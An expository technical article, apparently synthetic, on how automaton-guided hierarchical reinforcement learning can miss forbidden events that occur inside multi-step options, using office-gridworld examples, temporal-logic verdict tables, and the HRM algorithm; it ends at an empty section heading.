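# Missed events between labelled observations in automaton-guided hierarchical reinforcement learning

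## Reward machines, options and labelling functions

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. When a task has several stages, or rules about what must not happen along the way, designers often add a task automaton, a finite-state machine that reads which facts are true at a given moment and tracks progress and violations. Many agents also act in long stretches, such as "walk to the coffee machine". If the automaton reads the facts only at the end of each stretch, it can miss a forbidden event that starts and ends between readings.

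The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a probability p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a, s′), and a discount factor γ that gives less weight to later rewards. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and the agent searches for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

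Many ordinary tasks break the Markov condition on rewards. "Bring coffee to the office" should reward the agent when it enters the office with coffee, but its position on the map does not show whether it has been to the coffee machine. Reward machines supply the missing memory. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced them, and *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) later gave a cleaner definition.

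A reward machine has no direct access to the environment state. Its input is a label, the set of propositions true at one moment, where a proposition is a statement such as "the agent is on a decoration". If P is the finite set of propositions that matter for the task, a labelling function

L : S × A × S → 2ᴾ

takes one transition (the old state, the action, the new state) and returns a subset of P. Some authors define it more narrowly. In *RM-VLM* (2026) the function maps a single state to a label, and in *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) it maps the agent's observation to one. The difference is easy to pass over, but a function of the new state alone can only describe where a movement ended, while a function of the whole transition could in principle also report something that happened during it.

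Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* that most methods for learning reward machines assume the labelling function never misdetects an event, and they build a method for sensors that sometimes do. A missed event is a different fault, because the function would have returned the right label if anything had called it at the right moment.

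The machine consists of a finite set U of states, an initial state u₀, a set F of terminal states, a transition function δᵤ that maps a machine state and a label to the next machine state, and a reward function δᵣ. In the general version, δᵣ assigns a reward function to each machine state. In what Toro Icarte and colleagues call a simple reward machine, δᵣ maps a machine state and a label to a number, which is enough for the examples below. When the agent moves from s to s′ by action a while the machine is in state u, the machine moves to δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)) and outputs the reward δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)). By definition, this happens at every step the agent takes in the environment.

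### The office gridworld

The running example in this literature is a small office building. In Parac and colleagues' version, it is a 12 by 9 grid, and the agent moves one cell up, down, left or right, or stays where it is if a wall blocks the way. Some cells hold a coffee machine (c), the mail (m), the office (o) or a decoration (d), and four more are marked A to D. The agent breaks a decoration by stepping on it. The labelling function depends only on the cell the agent has just entered, so most labels are empty and the rest contain one proposition.

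The task is to fetch coffee and bring it to the office without stepping on any decoration. Its machine has two working states, u₀ (the agent has no coffee yet) and u₁ (the agent has coffee), and six edges that cover everything that can happen.

| Machine state | Condition on the label | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | no coffee, no decoration | u₀ | 0 |
| u₀ | coffee, no decoration | u₁ | 0 |
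| u₀ | decoration | terminal | 0 |
| u₁ | no office, no decoration | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁ | office, no decoration | terminal | 1 |
| u₁ | decoration | terminal | 0 |

Parac and colleagues trace a short successful run. The agent starts at cell (4, 6), steps left onto the coffee machine, steps back, and goes down twice into the office. The labels are { }, {c}, { }, { }, {o}. The reward machine stays in u₀ on the first label, moves to u₁ on the second, stays there for the next two, and reaches the terminal state on the last, with a reward of 1.

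Breaking a decoration ends the episode with no negative reward, so the agent only loses its chance of earning the 1. *Lecture 2*, a set of teaching slides on reward machines by Alechina and Logan, includes a coffee-and-mail version in which breaking a decoration gives a reward of minus infinity. Parac and colleagues split the terminal states into an accepting one for success and a rejecting one for unrecoverable failure. Under any of these conventions, the penalty depends on the machine receiving a label that contains d.

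The reward depends on history if the state is only the agent's position, but it is Markov over pairs (s, u) of environment state and machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that the environment together with its reward machine is equivalent to an ordinary MDP on these pairs, so any standard learning algorithm applies. The office has at most 216 such pairs, from 108 cells and two working machine states. A finite machine can only distinguish histories that regular expressions can tell apart. For example, it can record that the agent has been to the coffee machine, but not an unbounded count of the visits.

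### Options

Learning one step at a time is slow when the reward lies hundreds of steps away. In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) proposed letting the agent choose among options, which are courses of action that last several steps. An option consists of an initiation set I, the states in which the agent may start it; a policy π, which picks the actions while it runs; and a termination condition β, which gives the probability, after each action, that the option stops in the state just reached. Their example is opening a door. The agent may start the option wherever a door is present, the policy covers reaching for, grasping and turning the knob, and the option ends once the door is open.

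In the office, "fetch coffee" could be an option that may start in any cell, follows some route to the coffee machine, and terminates there with probability 1. A single step left is also an option, which always lasts one step. A boundary is the moment when one option ends and the agent chooses the next.

If we look at the agent only when options start and end, its decisions form a semi-Markov decision process (SMDP) rather than an MDP, because options take different lengths of time. An SMDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, an expected discounted reward and a joint probability distribution over the next state and the time it takes to get there. Sutton and colleagues prove that any MDP with a fixed set of options that the agent always runs to termination forms an SMDP. This is because, once the agent has started option o in state s, the probability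 of each outcome depends only on the MDP's transition probabilities and the option's π and β, not on anything that happened before s.

This is what makes options attractive for planning. A planner needs only two things about an option o started in state s. One is the expected discounted reward collected along the way,

rₛᵒ = E[ rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹ rₜ₊ₖ ],

where k is the number of steps the option happens to take. The other is a discounted prediction of the end state, which for each possible s′ adds up, over all durations k, the probability of ending in s′ after k steps multiplied by γᵏ. If γ is 0.9 and an option always ends at a certain doorway after five steps, the entry for that doorway is 0.9⁵, about 0.59, and every other entry is zero. The value of choosing the option is then rₛᵒ plus the value of each end state weighted by its entry. The planner never has to visit the cells in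 between.

Sutton and colleagues measured the gain in a gridworld of four rooms joined by hallways. Each action moved the agent in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and in one of the other three directions otherwise. Eight ready-made options took the agent from anywhere in a room to one of its two exits. The researchers ran value iteration, a planning method that repeatedly recomputes the value of every state from the values of its successors, with the goal at a hallway. With single steps, accurate values spread from the goal by one cell per iteration, and most of the grid still had its starting value of zero after two iterations. With the hallway options, the rooms next to the goal had accurate values after one iteration, and the whole grid did after two.

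The authors admit that a hallway goal is a favourable case. When they moved the goal to the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could never reach it. The planner needed single steps as well, but it still had a close approximation everywhere by the fourth iteration. The authors also cite others' work in which extra options slowed planning.

The compression discards the path, which matters when a rule depends on the path. Suppose two routes of equal length lead from the same cell to the coffee machine, and one crosses a decoration. The routes have the same end cell and duration, and also the same reward, because the office reward machine gives a reward of 0 for a broken decoration. If the planner describes the world by cells alone, the two routes produce identical models. The models differ only if the state also includes the reward machine's state and the reward machine has read the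 labels along the way, because then one route ends in u₁ and the other in a terminal state.

Options do not make this loss unavoidable. An option is a policy that takes ordinary steps in an ordinary MDP, so a labelling function could be applied to every transition it makes. Sutton and colleagues complain that SMDP methods treat each option as an "indivisible, opaque unit" and jump from its first state to its last. Much of their paper concerns ways of looking inside options, for example by interrupting one when a better one becomes available.

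### Temporal formulas and the automata behind them

Drawing a machine by hand is manageable for six edges. For longer tasks, designers write the requirement as a formula of linear temporal logic and let software build the machine. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, define the version that suits tasks with an end. It evaluates formulas on a trace, a finite sequence of labels, and adds four operators to the usual "and", "or" and "not":

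- *Next* a (written X a) holds at a position if the trace has a following position and a holds there.
- a *until* b (a U b) holds if b holds at the present position or some later one, and a holds at every position from the present up to, but not including, that one.
- *Eventually* a (F a) holds if a holds now or at some later position in the trace.
- *Always* a (G a) holds if a holds at every position from now to the end.

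The coffee task becomes G ¬d ∧ F(c ∧ F o), where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The formula requires that the agent never encounter a decoration, and that it at some point get coffee and later reach the office. The temporal operators refer to positions in the trace, so "next" means the next label in the sequence, however much time has passed in the building since the last one.

Each formula of this kind has an equivalent finite automaton. The automaton for G ¬d needs only two states. It stays in the first until a label contains d, then moves permanently to the second, which records the violation. The automaton for a U b waits while labels contain a but not b, accepts permanently once a label contains b, and rejects permanently if a label contains neither. Alechina and Logan describe the usual method. Software turns the formula into a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible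 next states for one label, then converts it into a deterministic one, and finally attaches rewards, for instance 1 on entering an accepting terminal state and 0 before that. In the worst case, the size of the resulting automaton is doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

They also state that an optimal policy learned with such a machine is guaranteed to satisfy the formula if any policy can. The learning algorithm in their slides updates the machine after every single action, and the guarantee applies to the trace used in those updates.

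*LTL and Beyond*, a 2019 paper by Camacho and colleagues, argued for translating specifications in a range of languages, not just logical formulas, into reward machines. Automata can also express properties that these formulas cannot. For example, De Giacomo and Vardi note that no formula in their finite-trace logic can express that a trace has even length.

### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists have long distinguished requirements that forbid something from those that demand something. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) defined this distinction precisely. They treat a program run as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state forever if the program stops, and a property as a set of such sequences.

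A property is a safety property if every sequence that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy the property. "Never step on a decoration" is a safety property because once the agent has stepped on one, nothing it does later can undo the violation. A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. "Eventually deliver the coffee" is a liveness property if we count all logically possible continuations, including those the agent can't carry out in its environment. *Safety and Liveness* (Tripakis, 2019) gives an equivalent condition for liveness, which is that the beginnings of the sequences in the property include every finite sequence.

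Many requirements belong to neither class, but Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In their example, only events of one type may happen until an event of another type occurs. This requires that nothing else happens before that event (safety) and that the event eventually happens (liveness). The coffee task combines the same two requirements, since the decorations must stay unbroken until the delivery and the delivery must eventually happen.

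The word "liveness" fits less well on finite traces, as De Giacomo and Vardi remark, because an episode that ends without a delivery has failed to deliver. An "eventually" requirement can still be met until the episode ends and fails only then, whereas an "always" requirement fails permanently at the first step that violates it.

Alpern and Schneider say that if the bad thing ruled out by a safety property occurs, "there is an identifiable point at which this can be recognized". That point is a position in the complete sequence of states. If an automaton receives a sequence with some positions left out, the point may be one of the missing positions.

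## What a missed event is and which requirements it corrupts

In an episode of n steps, L₀ is the label of the starting state and Lₜ = L(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, sₜ) is the label after step t. The full trace is L₀, L₁, …, Lₙ. The agent switches options at the boundaries b₀ = 0 < b₁ < … < bₘ = n, and the boundary trace keeps only the labels at those times. Under boundary-only labelling, an option that lasts k steps therefore leaves k − 1 labels unread.

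A proposition p may be true during several separate stretches of an episode. Each stretch runs from a step i to a step j, with p false just before and after. The stretch is a missed event if it lies strictly inside a single option, that is, if bₖ₋₁ < i ≤ j < bₖ for some k. If the stretch includes a boundary step, the label there contains p and the automaton receives it, though perhaps several steps after p became true.

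### A five-step option

The agent in the office building has fetched its coffee, so the reward machine is in u₁. The agent now chooses an option that takes it to the office in five steps, crossing a decoration on the third.

| Step | Label | Per-step labelling | Boundary-only labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | { } | stays in u₁, reward 0 | no reading |
| 2 | { } | stays in u₁, reward 0 | no reading |
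| 3 | {d} | terminal, reward 0 | no reading |
| 4 | { } | episode over | no reading |
| 5 | {o} | episode over | terminal, reward 1 |

With per-step labelling, the agent fails the task at step 3. With boundary-only labelling, the machine receives only {o} from this option and gives the full reward. The condition on the rewarded edge, "office, no decoration", doesn't prevent this because it applies only to the current label, and there is no decoration in the office cell. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe their machine as giving a reward of 1 if and only if the agent delivers the coffee without breaking a decoration, but the "only if" depends on the machine receiving every label.

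The error also affects what the agent learns. Let γ be 0.9, and suppose the direct route takes five steps and a detour around the decoration takes seven. The direct route has a return of zero under per-step labelling, but under boundary-only labelling its return is 0.9⁴, about 0.66, compared with 0.9⁶, about 0.53, for the detour. An agent that maximises reward under boundary-only labelling will therefore learn to walk over the decoration.

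*Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2024) calls a finite trace definitive for a formula when every continuation gives the same answer. The labels up to step 3 are definitive for "always not d", which is false whatever follows. The boundary trace does not show this, and the machine ends the episode when it reads {o}, so the wrong result is final.

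### Missed, misread and unobservable

A misread label is one of two other faults that can keep a true proposition out of the automaton's input. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) gives each proposition a sensor with a certain sensitivity, the probability of detecting the proposition when it is true, and uses Bayes' rule to turn each sensor reading into a degree of belief. The rule can't be applied at step 3 of the example because there is no sensor reading at that step.

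The other is an unobservable proposition. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) considers monitors that receive every position of a trace but cannot tell whether certain propositions hold there. The paper contrasts this with earlier work in which the monitor receives only samples taken at intervals. If the agent cannot tell decaffeinated coffee from ordinary coffee, then "the coffee is decaffeinated" is unobservable in the office, and reading labels more often will not help. More frequent readings do help with a missed event, at least if the event lasts until the end of some time step.

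The three faults can occur together. If an agent has a poor decoration sensor and also reads it only at boundaries, a better sensor will fix only the first fault.

### The direction of the error

A missed event makes the automaton too lenient or too strict, depending on the form of the requirement. The table gives a small example of each form and treats each trace as a finished episode. Boundaries fall at the first and last labels.

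| Requirement | Full trace | Correct verdict | Boundary trace | Verdict at boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always not b | { }, {b}, { } | violated | { }, { } | satisfied |
| eventually a | { }, {a}, { } | satisfied | { }, { } | violated |
| not b until a | { }, {b}, {a} | violated | { }, {a} | satisfied |
| not b until a | { }, {a}, {b} | satisfied | { }, {b} | violated |
| whenever a, eventually b | { }, {a}, { } | violated | { }, { } | satisfied |
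| whenever a, eventually b | {a}, {b}, { } | satisfied | {a}, { } | violated |
| next a | { }, { }, {a} | violated | { }, {a} | satisfied |
| next a | {a}, {a}, { } | satisfied | {a}, { } | violated |

The nearest general theory comes from work on monitoring one machine from another, such as a spacecraft from a ground station. In *What can we monitor over unreliable channels?*, Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister (2021) model a bad connection as a set of changes to a trace. One change, loss, deletes a label and leaves no gap. They call a verdict trustworthy under loss if, whenever the monitor reaches that verdict on the damaged trace, it would also have reached it on the original.

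They do not discuss options, but their positive results carry over because a boundary trace is a full trace with some labels deleted. A verdict that holds whichever labels are deleted also holds when only those in the middle of an option are deleted. The negative results may not carry over, because an option always keeps its last label, whereas an unreliable channel may delete the last label of a trace. The small cases in the table provide the missing evidence, since each one is a possible two-step option.

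#### "Always not p"

For this form, missed events can hide a violation but cannot create one. If the boundary trace violates "always not p", then some boundary label contains p. That label is also part of the full trace, so the full trace violates the requirement too, whatever the unread labels were.

Now suppose the boundary trace satisfies "always not p" and at least one option lasted two or more steps. Adding p to an unread label leaves the boundary trace unchanged but makes the full trace violate the requirement. The same boundary trace is therefore compatible with both a clean episode and a violation. Ruling out the violation requires other knowledge, such as a floor plan with no decorations near the option's route.

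Kauffman and colleagues find the same asymmetry more generally. They call a property permissive if adding labels to a violating trace can never repair it, as with "always not p", and they find that a verdict of "false" is trustworthy under loss for such properties. They also show that if losing many labels can make a verdict untrustworthy, losing a single label can too. Short options are less likely to contain a missed event, but even then a verdict of "satisfied" isn't proof.

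#### "Eventually p"

If the requirement is that p happens at some point, a missed event can make it look unsatisfied when it was satisfied. A boundary label containing p means that p happened, but p may still have happened inside an option if no boundary label contains it. Kauffman and colleagues call such properties tolerant, because a trace that satisfies them still does so after labels are added. A verdict of "true" is therefore reliable for these properties, but a verdict of "false" may be wrong.

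In one of the office tasks that Parać and colleagues use, the agent must visit the marked cells A, B, C and D in order. Suppose an option to B happens to pass over A. The full trace contains A and then B, so the agent has finished half the task. The boundary trace contains only B, so the automaton still requires A. The agent has to walk back to A, which takes time and reduces its reward but breaks no rule.

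The coffee task combines the two forms. A verdict of failure is right if the automaton reads a decoration at a boundary. It may be wrong if the episode runs out without a delivery on the boundary trace, because the agent may have collected the coffee or entered the office in the middle of an option. A verdict of success may also be wrong, as the five-step trace shows.

#### "Not b until a"

Missed events can make the automaton wrongly accept or wrongly reject this requirement. Suppose the agent must not enter the office before it has coffee, ¬o U c. An option that cuts through the office on the way to the coffee machine produces { }, {o}, { }, {c}. The automaton sees only the boundary label {c} and accepts, even though the agent entered the office first. Another option crosses the coffee machine on the way to the office and produces { }, {c}, { }, {o}. The automaton sees only {o} and rejects,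 even though the agent got coffee first.

The one-sided result for "always not p" does not hold for all safety properties. If the task no longer requires the agent to get coffee, the remaining requirement, "no office before coffee", is a pure safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, but a boundary violation of it can still be false. An earlier coffee label excuses the office label, and that coffee label may have been missed. A violation of "always not p" can't be false in this way, because no additional label could excuse the forbidden one.

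Kushwaha, Purandare and Dwyer (2020), in *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams*, warn that if a software monitor treats an incomplete event stream as the original, it can miss a violation or report a false one. Their running example is a program that goes through a collection item by item. It creates an iterator (c), fetches the next item (n), and must not fetch another after it has updated the collection (u). The stream cnnunnun breaks this rule, but if the two updates are lost, the monitor receives cnnnnn, which obeys it.

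#### "Whenever p, eventually q"

A requirement of this kind creates an obligation each time p occurs, and the next q fulfils it. For example, whenever the agent picks up the mail, it must eventually go to the office. If the pick-up is the missed event, the automaton never registers the obligation, and the agent can end the episode still holding the mail without a recorded violation. If the visit to the office is the missed event, the automaton still marks the obligation as outstanding although the agent has met it.

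A missed pick-up is harmless if the agent later ends an option in the office, because that visit would have met the obligation. The fault is therefore hard to find by testing, since an agent that usually finishes its rounds at the office will pass nearly every test.

While an episode is still running, neither error is necessarily final. Kauffman and colleagues use a scale on which an unfinished trace is "presumably true" if no obligation is outstanding and "presumably false" if one is, and a missed event makes the monitor give the wrong one of these verdicts. If the monitor's only possible verdicts are "true", "false" and "undecided", and the system might run forever, its verdict for this requirement is always "undecided". Loss cannot corrupt that verdict, but the verdict carries no information even without loss. Kauffman and colleagues find that only properties of this type, which no finite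 trace can confirm or refute, are fully immune to loss.

#### Formulas with "next"

The last two rows of the table contain no missed event. In { }, { }, {a}, the unread label is empty, but deleting it still changes the verdict on "next a", because the next label is now the one at the next boundary, which could be two or two hundred steps away.

A designer who writes "after the alarm, the agent must stand still at the next step" will therefore get a different rule from the one intended, even if the agent reads every proposition correctly and none becomes true and then false again between readings. If the designer wants a rule about boundaries, the formula is fine as it stands, but it does not constrain individual steps.

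### When skipping labels does no harm

Many unread labels make no difference. For example, the agent could repeatedly skip the label of an empty corridor cell without consequence. Either of two conditions guarantees that an unread label makes no difference.

#### Every skipped label is a self-loop

Let u be the automaton's state when the option starts, and suppose that every label strictly inside the option satisfies δᵤ(u, Lₜ) = u, so reading it leaves the automaton in u. Then just before the option's last step, an automaton that reads every label and one that reads only at boundaries are both in u. They read the same label at the last step and move to the same state. The same argument applies to the next option, so the two automata agree at every boundary as long as the condition holds. Their rewards also agree if the self-loops give a reward of 0, as they do in the office machine. If a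 self-loop instead gave a small penalty per step, the agent that reads only at boundaries would avoid most of it.

In the five-step trace, the automaton starts in u₁, whose self-loop covers labels with no office and no decoration. It covers the labels at steps 1, 2 and 4, but not the one at step 3, which includes a decoration, so the condition gives no guarantee. If the third cell held the mail instead, the self-loop would cover every skipped label. "The agent is at the mail" would still be a missed event by definition, but it would be harmless because mail doesn't affect the coffee task.

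Whether missing an event does harm also depends on the automaton state in which the option starts. Missing the coffee event on the same route across the coffee machine is harmless in u₁, where the agent already has coffee, but harmful in u₀, where the event would advance the automaton.

The condition concerns labels that nobody read, so the designer needs some guarantee about the option's route to know that it holds. That guarantee may be hard to get if the environment is random or a neural network chooses the steps.

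#### Only repeated labels are dropped

The second condition concerns the formula. Two traces are stutter-equivalent if one can be turned into the other by adding or removing consecutive copies of labels, always leaving at least one copy. *On the Complexity of Linear Temporal Logic with Team Semantics* (2020), which follows Peled and Wilke's definition, gives the example of a trace that starts {p}, {q} and then repeats {z} forever. Doubling the {q} gives an equivalent trace, but removing it does not.

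A property is stutter-invariant if any two stutter-equivalent traces either both satisfy it or both violate it. Every temporal formula without "next" is stutter-invariant. *Stutter-invariant temporal properties are expressible without the next-time operator* (Peled and Wilke, 1997) proves the converse, that every stutter-invariant temporal formula is equivalent to one without "next". That paper considers infinite traces, but *Bounded LTL Model Checking with Stable Models* also defines stutter equivalence for finite traces, which is the version that applies to episodes.

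So if the requirement is stutter-invariant and boundary-only labelling drops nothing but repeats, the verdict cannot change. Stutter-invariance is usually easy to check. *Events in Property Patterns* lists rules for building stutter-invariant formulas. Plain propositions qualify, and so does any formula that combines qualifying parts with "not", "and", "or", "always", "eventually" and "until". The coffee formula is built this way, so it is stutter-invariant.

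A formula meant to count visits may count repeated labels instead. For example, a designer might ask for two visits to the coffee machine by writing F(c ∧ X F c), which means "coffee at some point, and coffee again at the next label or later". If an agent at the coffee machine walks into a wall, it stays where it is and produces {c} twice in a row, so a single visit satisfies the formula. If the repeated label is dropped, the formula is no longer satisfied.

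The other half of the condition, that only repeats go missing, is harder to meet. It rightly fails on the five-step trace, where {d} is not a copy of either neighbour, but it also fails on a safe route. If the agent walks from the coffee machine to the office through three empty cells, the full trace is {c}, { }, { }, { }, {o} and the boundary trace is {c}, {o}. The whole block of empty labels is missing, not just the surplus copies. The self-loop condition still guarantees the right result for the coffee task on this route, but avoiding "next" in the formula is not enough on its own to do so.

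The stutter condition suits propositions that stay true for many steps. Suppose every cell, including doorways, belongs to exactly one room, each room has a proposition that is true only while the agent is in it, and each option runs until the agent enters a new room. An option that crosses room B into room C then starts from a reading of {B}, produces the labels {B}, {B}, {B}, {C}, and ends with a reading of {C}. The skipped labels are all the same as the starting label.

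#### Formulas that tolerate repeats in one direction

Even a formula that is sensitive to repeats may be reliable in one direction. Paviot-Adet, Poitrenaud and colleagues (2022) study this in *Structural Reductions and Stutter Sensitive Properties* for program verification, where tools fuse several instructions into one step to save work, much as an option fuses several moves. They call a property shortening-insensitive if removing repeats from a satisfying trace always leaves it satisfying. For example, if an agent meets a deadline of ten steps to reach the coffee machine, a trace with fewer repeats still meets it.

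For a requirement of this kind, a boundary violation is real as long as only repeats disappear, because an agent that misses the deadline on the shortened trace also missed it on the full one. Boundary satisfaction is unreliable, because skipping labels makes the agent look faster than it was. For minimum waiting times, satisfaction is reliable and violation is not. In their experiments, Paviot-Adet and colleagues found that most of the repeat-sensitive properties that were not randomly generated were reliable in one of the two directions.

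#### Propositions that stay true

A designer can also replace the proposition "the agent is on a decoration" with "a decoration is broken" (D), which stays true once it becomes true. The five-step trace becomes { }, { }, {D}, {D}, {D, o}. The automaton's single reading, two steps after the accident, now contains D, so the automaton correctly gives no reward.

Once D becomes true it stays true, so the reading at the option's boundary records it and D is, by definition, never a missed event. The self-loop condition still fails here, because {D} at step 3 would have moved the automaton out of u₁. The condition is sufficient for a correct result but not necessary. The stutter condition does apply to the rule "always not D", provided we first remove from the labels any propositions that the rule doesn't mention. The full trace, including the reading at the start of the option, is then three empty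 labels followed by three copies of {D}, and the boundary trace is { }, {D}.

This has two drawbacks. First, the labelling function receives only one transition at a time, so the environment state has to preserve the evidence, for instance as broken pieces on the floor. In a gridworld whose state is only the agent's position, D has nothing to refer to. Second, the verdict arrives late, and an agent in a building can break another decoration in the meantime. Kauffman and colleagues treat a late verdict as equivalent to a prompt one, which is reasonable when the aim is only to decide whether a log contains a violation.

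Lasting propositions also fail to preserve the order of events. Suppose "the agent has been in the office" and "the agent has had coffee" both stay true once triggered, and one option takes the agent through the office and then over the coffee machine. The boundary label contains both propositions. An automaton checking the rule "no office before coffee" wrongly accepts this label, because the first label it reads that contains the office also contains the coffee. It would reject the full trace, which has an earlier label with the office alone.

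## Reward machines that read a label at every step

A reward machine reads a label at every environment step, including steps inside an option, so an agent that uses options does not have to miss events. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* used this rule in 2018, and newer work still does. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025), for example, the machine updates its state and outputs a reward at each step, and it moves on as soon as the agent achieves the current subgoal. Some methods advance the automaton only once per option, but options do not require this.

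### One option for each edge of the machine

Toro Icarte and colleagues combine options with per-step labelling in an algorithm called hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM). HRM learns one option for each pair of connected machine states, and a high-level policy that chooses among the options. The option ⟨u, v⟩ is meant to move the machine from u to v. The agent may start it anywhere in the environment, as long as the machine is in u.

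The reward machine for the coffee task in the office example has six edges, so it has six possible options. Only two are useful: ⟨u₀, u₁⟩, which fetches the coffee, and ⟨u₁, delivered⟩, which takes it to the office. The other four either keep the machine in its current state or break a decoration. Toro Icarte and colleagues leave both kinds out of their experiments.

The termination condition depends on the machine as well as the environment. After a transition to environment state s′ and machine state u′, the option ⟨u, v⟩ stops with probability

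β(s′, u′) = 1 if u′ ≠ u or s′ is terminal, and 0 otherwise.

The algorithm can't evaluate this condition without a new label, so it needs one after every action. It repeats the following steps:

1. If no option is running, the high-level policy picks one.
2. The option's own policy picks an action, and the agent takes it.
3. The labelling function returns the label of that transition, and the machine returns its next state u′ and a reward.
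4. The algorithm uses the transition to improve the policies of all the options, including those that are not running.
5. If u′ differs from u, or the environment has reached a terminal state, the option ends and the algorithm updates the high-level policy. Otherwise, the same option picks the next action.

Step 4 trains each option with its own reward, which is the machine's reward plus a bonus r⁺ if the transition moves the machine from u to v, or plus a penalty r⁻ if it moves the machine to a third state. The paper's formula also applies r⁻ when the machine stays in u, but its text does not. This difference has no effect in the gridworld experiments, which set r⁺ to 1 and r⁻ to 0. With these values, the coffee option receives 1 for reaching the coffee. If it breaks a decoration, it receives nothing and ends, which is enough to teach the agent to walk around decorations.

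Because the bonus depends only on which machine state comes next, the machine needs separate terminal states for a delivery and for a broken decoration. If a designer merged them, the office option would earn 2 for a delivery (the machine's reward of 1 plus the bonus) and 1 for breaking a decoration (the bonus alone). With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent standing next to a decoration and eight steps from the office would value the delivery at 2 × 0.9⁷, about 0.96, and the broken decoration at 1. It would learn to break the decoration even though the machine had read every label correctly.

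In step 5, the algorithm adds up the machine's rewards during the option, discounting each by when it arrived. Unless the task is over, it then adds γᵏ times the value of the best option available next, where k is the number of steps the option took. It moves the high-level estimate for the chosen option part of the way towards this total. *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options* (2026) uses the same termination rule for agents that maximise their average reward per step instead of a discounted sum.

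### The five-step route under HRM

Suppose the agent has its coffee, the machine is in u₁, and the high-level policy picks ⟨u₁, delivered⟩. The option's policy has not yet learned to avoid the decoration on the third cell of the direct route. The first two actions produce empty labels, so the machine stays in u₁ and the option continues. The third action produces {d}, which moves the machine from u₁ to its terminal state for broken decorations, so the option stops. The high-level estimate for the option moves towards zero. Steps 4 and 5 do not happen, so the agent never reaches the office and the machine never reads {o}.

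Step 4 of the algorithm also uses this transition to train the coffee option, although that option was not running. Hitting a decoration ends the task from u₀ too, so the coffee option learns to avoid that cell. The algorithm can do this only because it has a label for the transition.

At step 3 in HRM, the machine records the violation and the option stops, but only the recording is needed to avoid a missed event. The 2018 paper includes for comparison an earlier hierarchical method that has one option per proposition and ends each option when its proposition becomes true. The researchers say they built the options to take such constraints into account, but taken literally, the rule would let an office option cross the decoration on its way to the office. The verdict would still be right, because the machine in that paper moves to a failure state when it reads the decoration. The agent can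 earn no further reward from that state, so the office label at step 5 earns it nothing.

### Detection and prevention

A label describes a transition that has already happened. The labelling function takes the new state s′ as an input, so it can't report the decoration until the agent is standing on it. HRM limits the damage because the agent can't break a second decoration in the same episode. In a simulation, every decoration is intact again when the next episode starts, but in a real building a broken decoration stays broken.

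The risk remains after the agent has learned a safe route if it continues to explore. In the gridworld experiments, the agent took a random action with probability 0.1. If its route passes through a cell next to one decoration, and a random action is equally likely to go in any of the four directions, the agent breaks the decoration on 2.5% of its visits to that cell.

A correct reading also doesn't guarantee a low reward at the moment of the violation. Toro Icarte and colleagues also test reward shaping, which adds small rewards for progress without changing the best policy. In the coffee task, with a discount factor of 0.9, their automatic version gives the agent a reward of 0.1 for each step on which it holds the coffee and nothing else happens, and 1.0 for breaking a decoration while holding the coffee. They point this out and explain that the method calculates the extra rewards from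 a number called the potential, which must be the same for good and bad terminal states.

The safe choice still has the higher total reward. On the five-step route, the agent collects 0.1, then 0.09 and 0.81 after discounting, for a total of 1, compared with about 1.66 for a clean five-step delivery. However, the reward at the moment of the accident is positive, so checking the training log for violations requires looking at the machine's states.

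### Short-sighted options

HRM learns quickly but can settle on a worse policy than methods without options. Toro Icarte and colleagues call HRM myopic because each option is trained to change the machine's state as soon as possible, regardless of what happens afterwards. In their office environment, the agent goes to the nearest coffee machine even if another is better placed for the rest of the trip.

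Suppose, for example, that one coffee machine is 3 steps from the agent and 12 steps from the office, while another is 5 steps from the agent and 4 steps from the office. The coffee option goes to the first machine because its discounted return for getting coffee there is 0.9² = 0.81, compared with 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 at the second. The whole task then takes 15 steps, with a discounted return of 0.9¹⁴ ≈ 0.23. Using the second machine would take 9 steps, with a discounted return of 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43. The high-level policy cannot correct this because it decides whether to fetch coffee but does not choose the machine.

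The researchers compared HRM with another of their methods, counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), which doesn't use options. CRM learns a single policy over pairs of environment state and machine state, and after every action it also works out what the machine would have done from each of its other states. In 60 runs on four office tasks, HRM improved faster at first, but only CRM reached optimal behaviour. In another test, a simulated cheetah-like robot had 1,000 time steps to run back and forth between two points. It completed about nine laps with CRM and six with HRM. With CRM, the robot learned to slow down before each turning point, whereas with HRM it arrived at full speed and overshot by a few steps.

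The overshoot would matter for safety if a forbidden area lay just past the turning point. Because the reward machine reads a label at every step, it would record the robot's entry into the area. But the option that built up the speed would already have ended and received its bonus, and the next option would start with the robot moving too fast to stop. HRM trains each option only up to its own termination, so the first option would never learn to brake.

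Short-sighted options do well when the subgoals lie along the best route. In a second task, the same robot had to reach five points in order in a single direction. HRM was the best method, and the robot finished in fewer than 90 steps.

### Machines that call other machines

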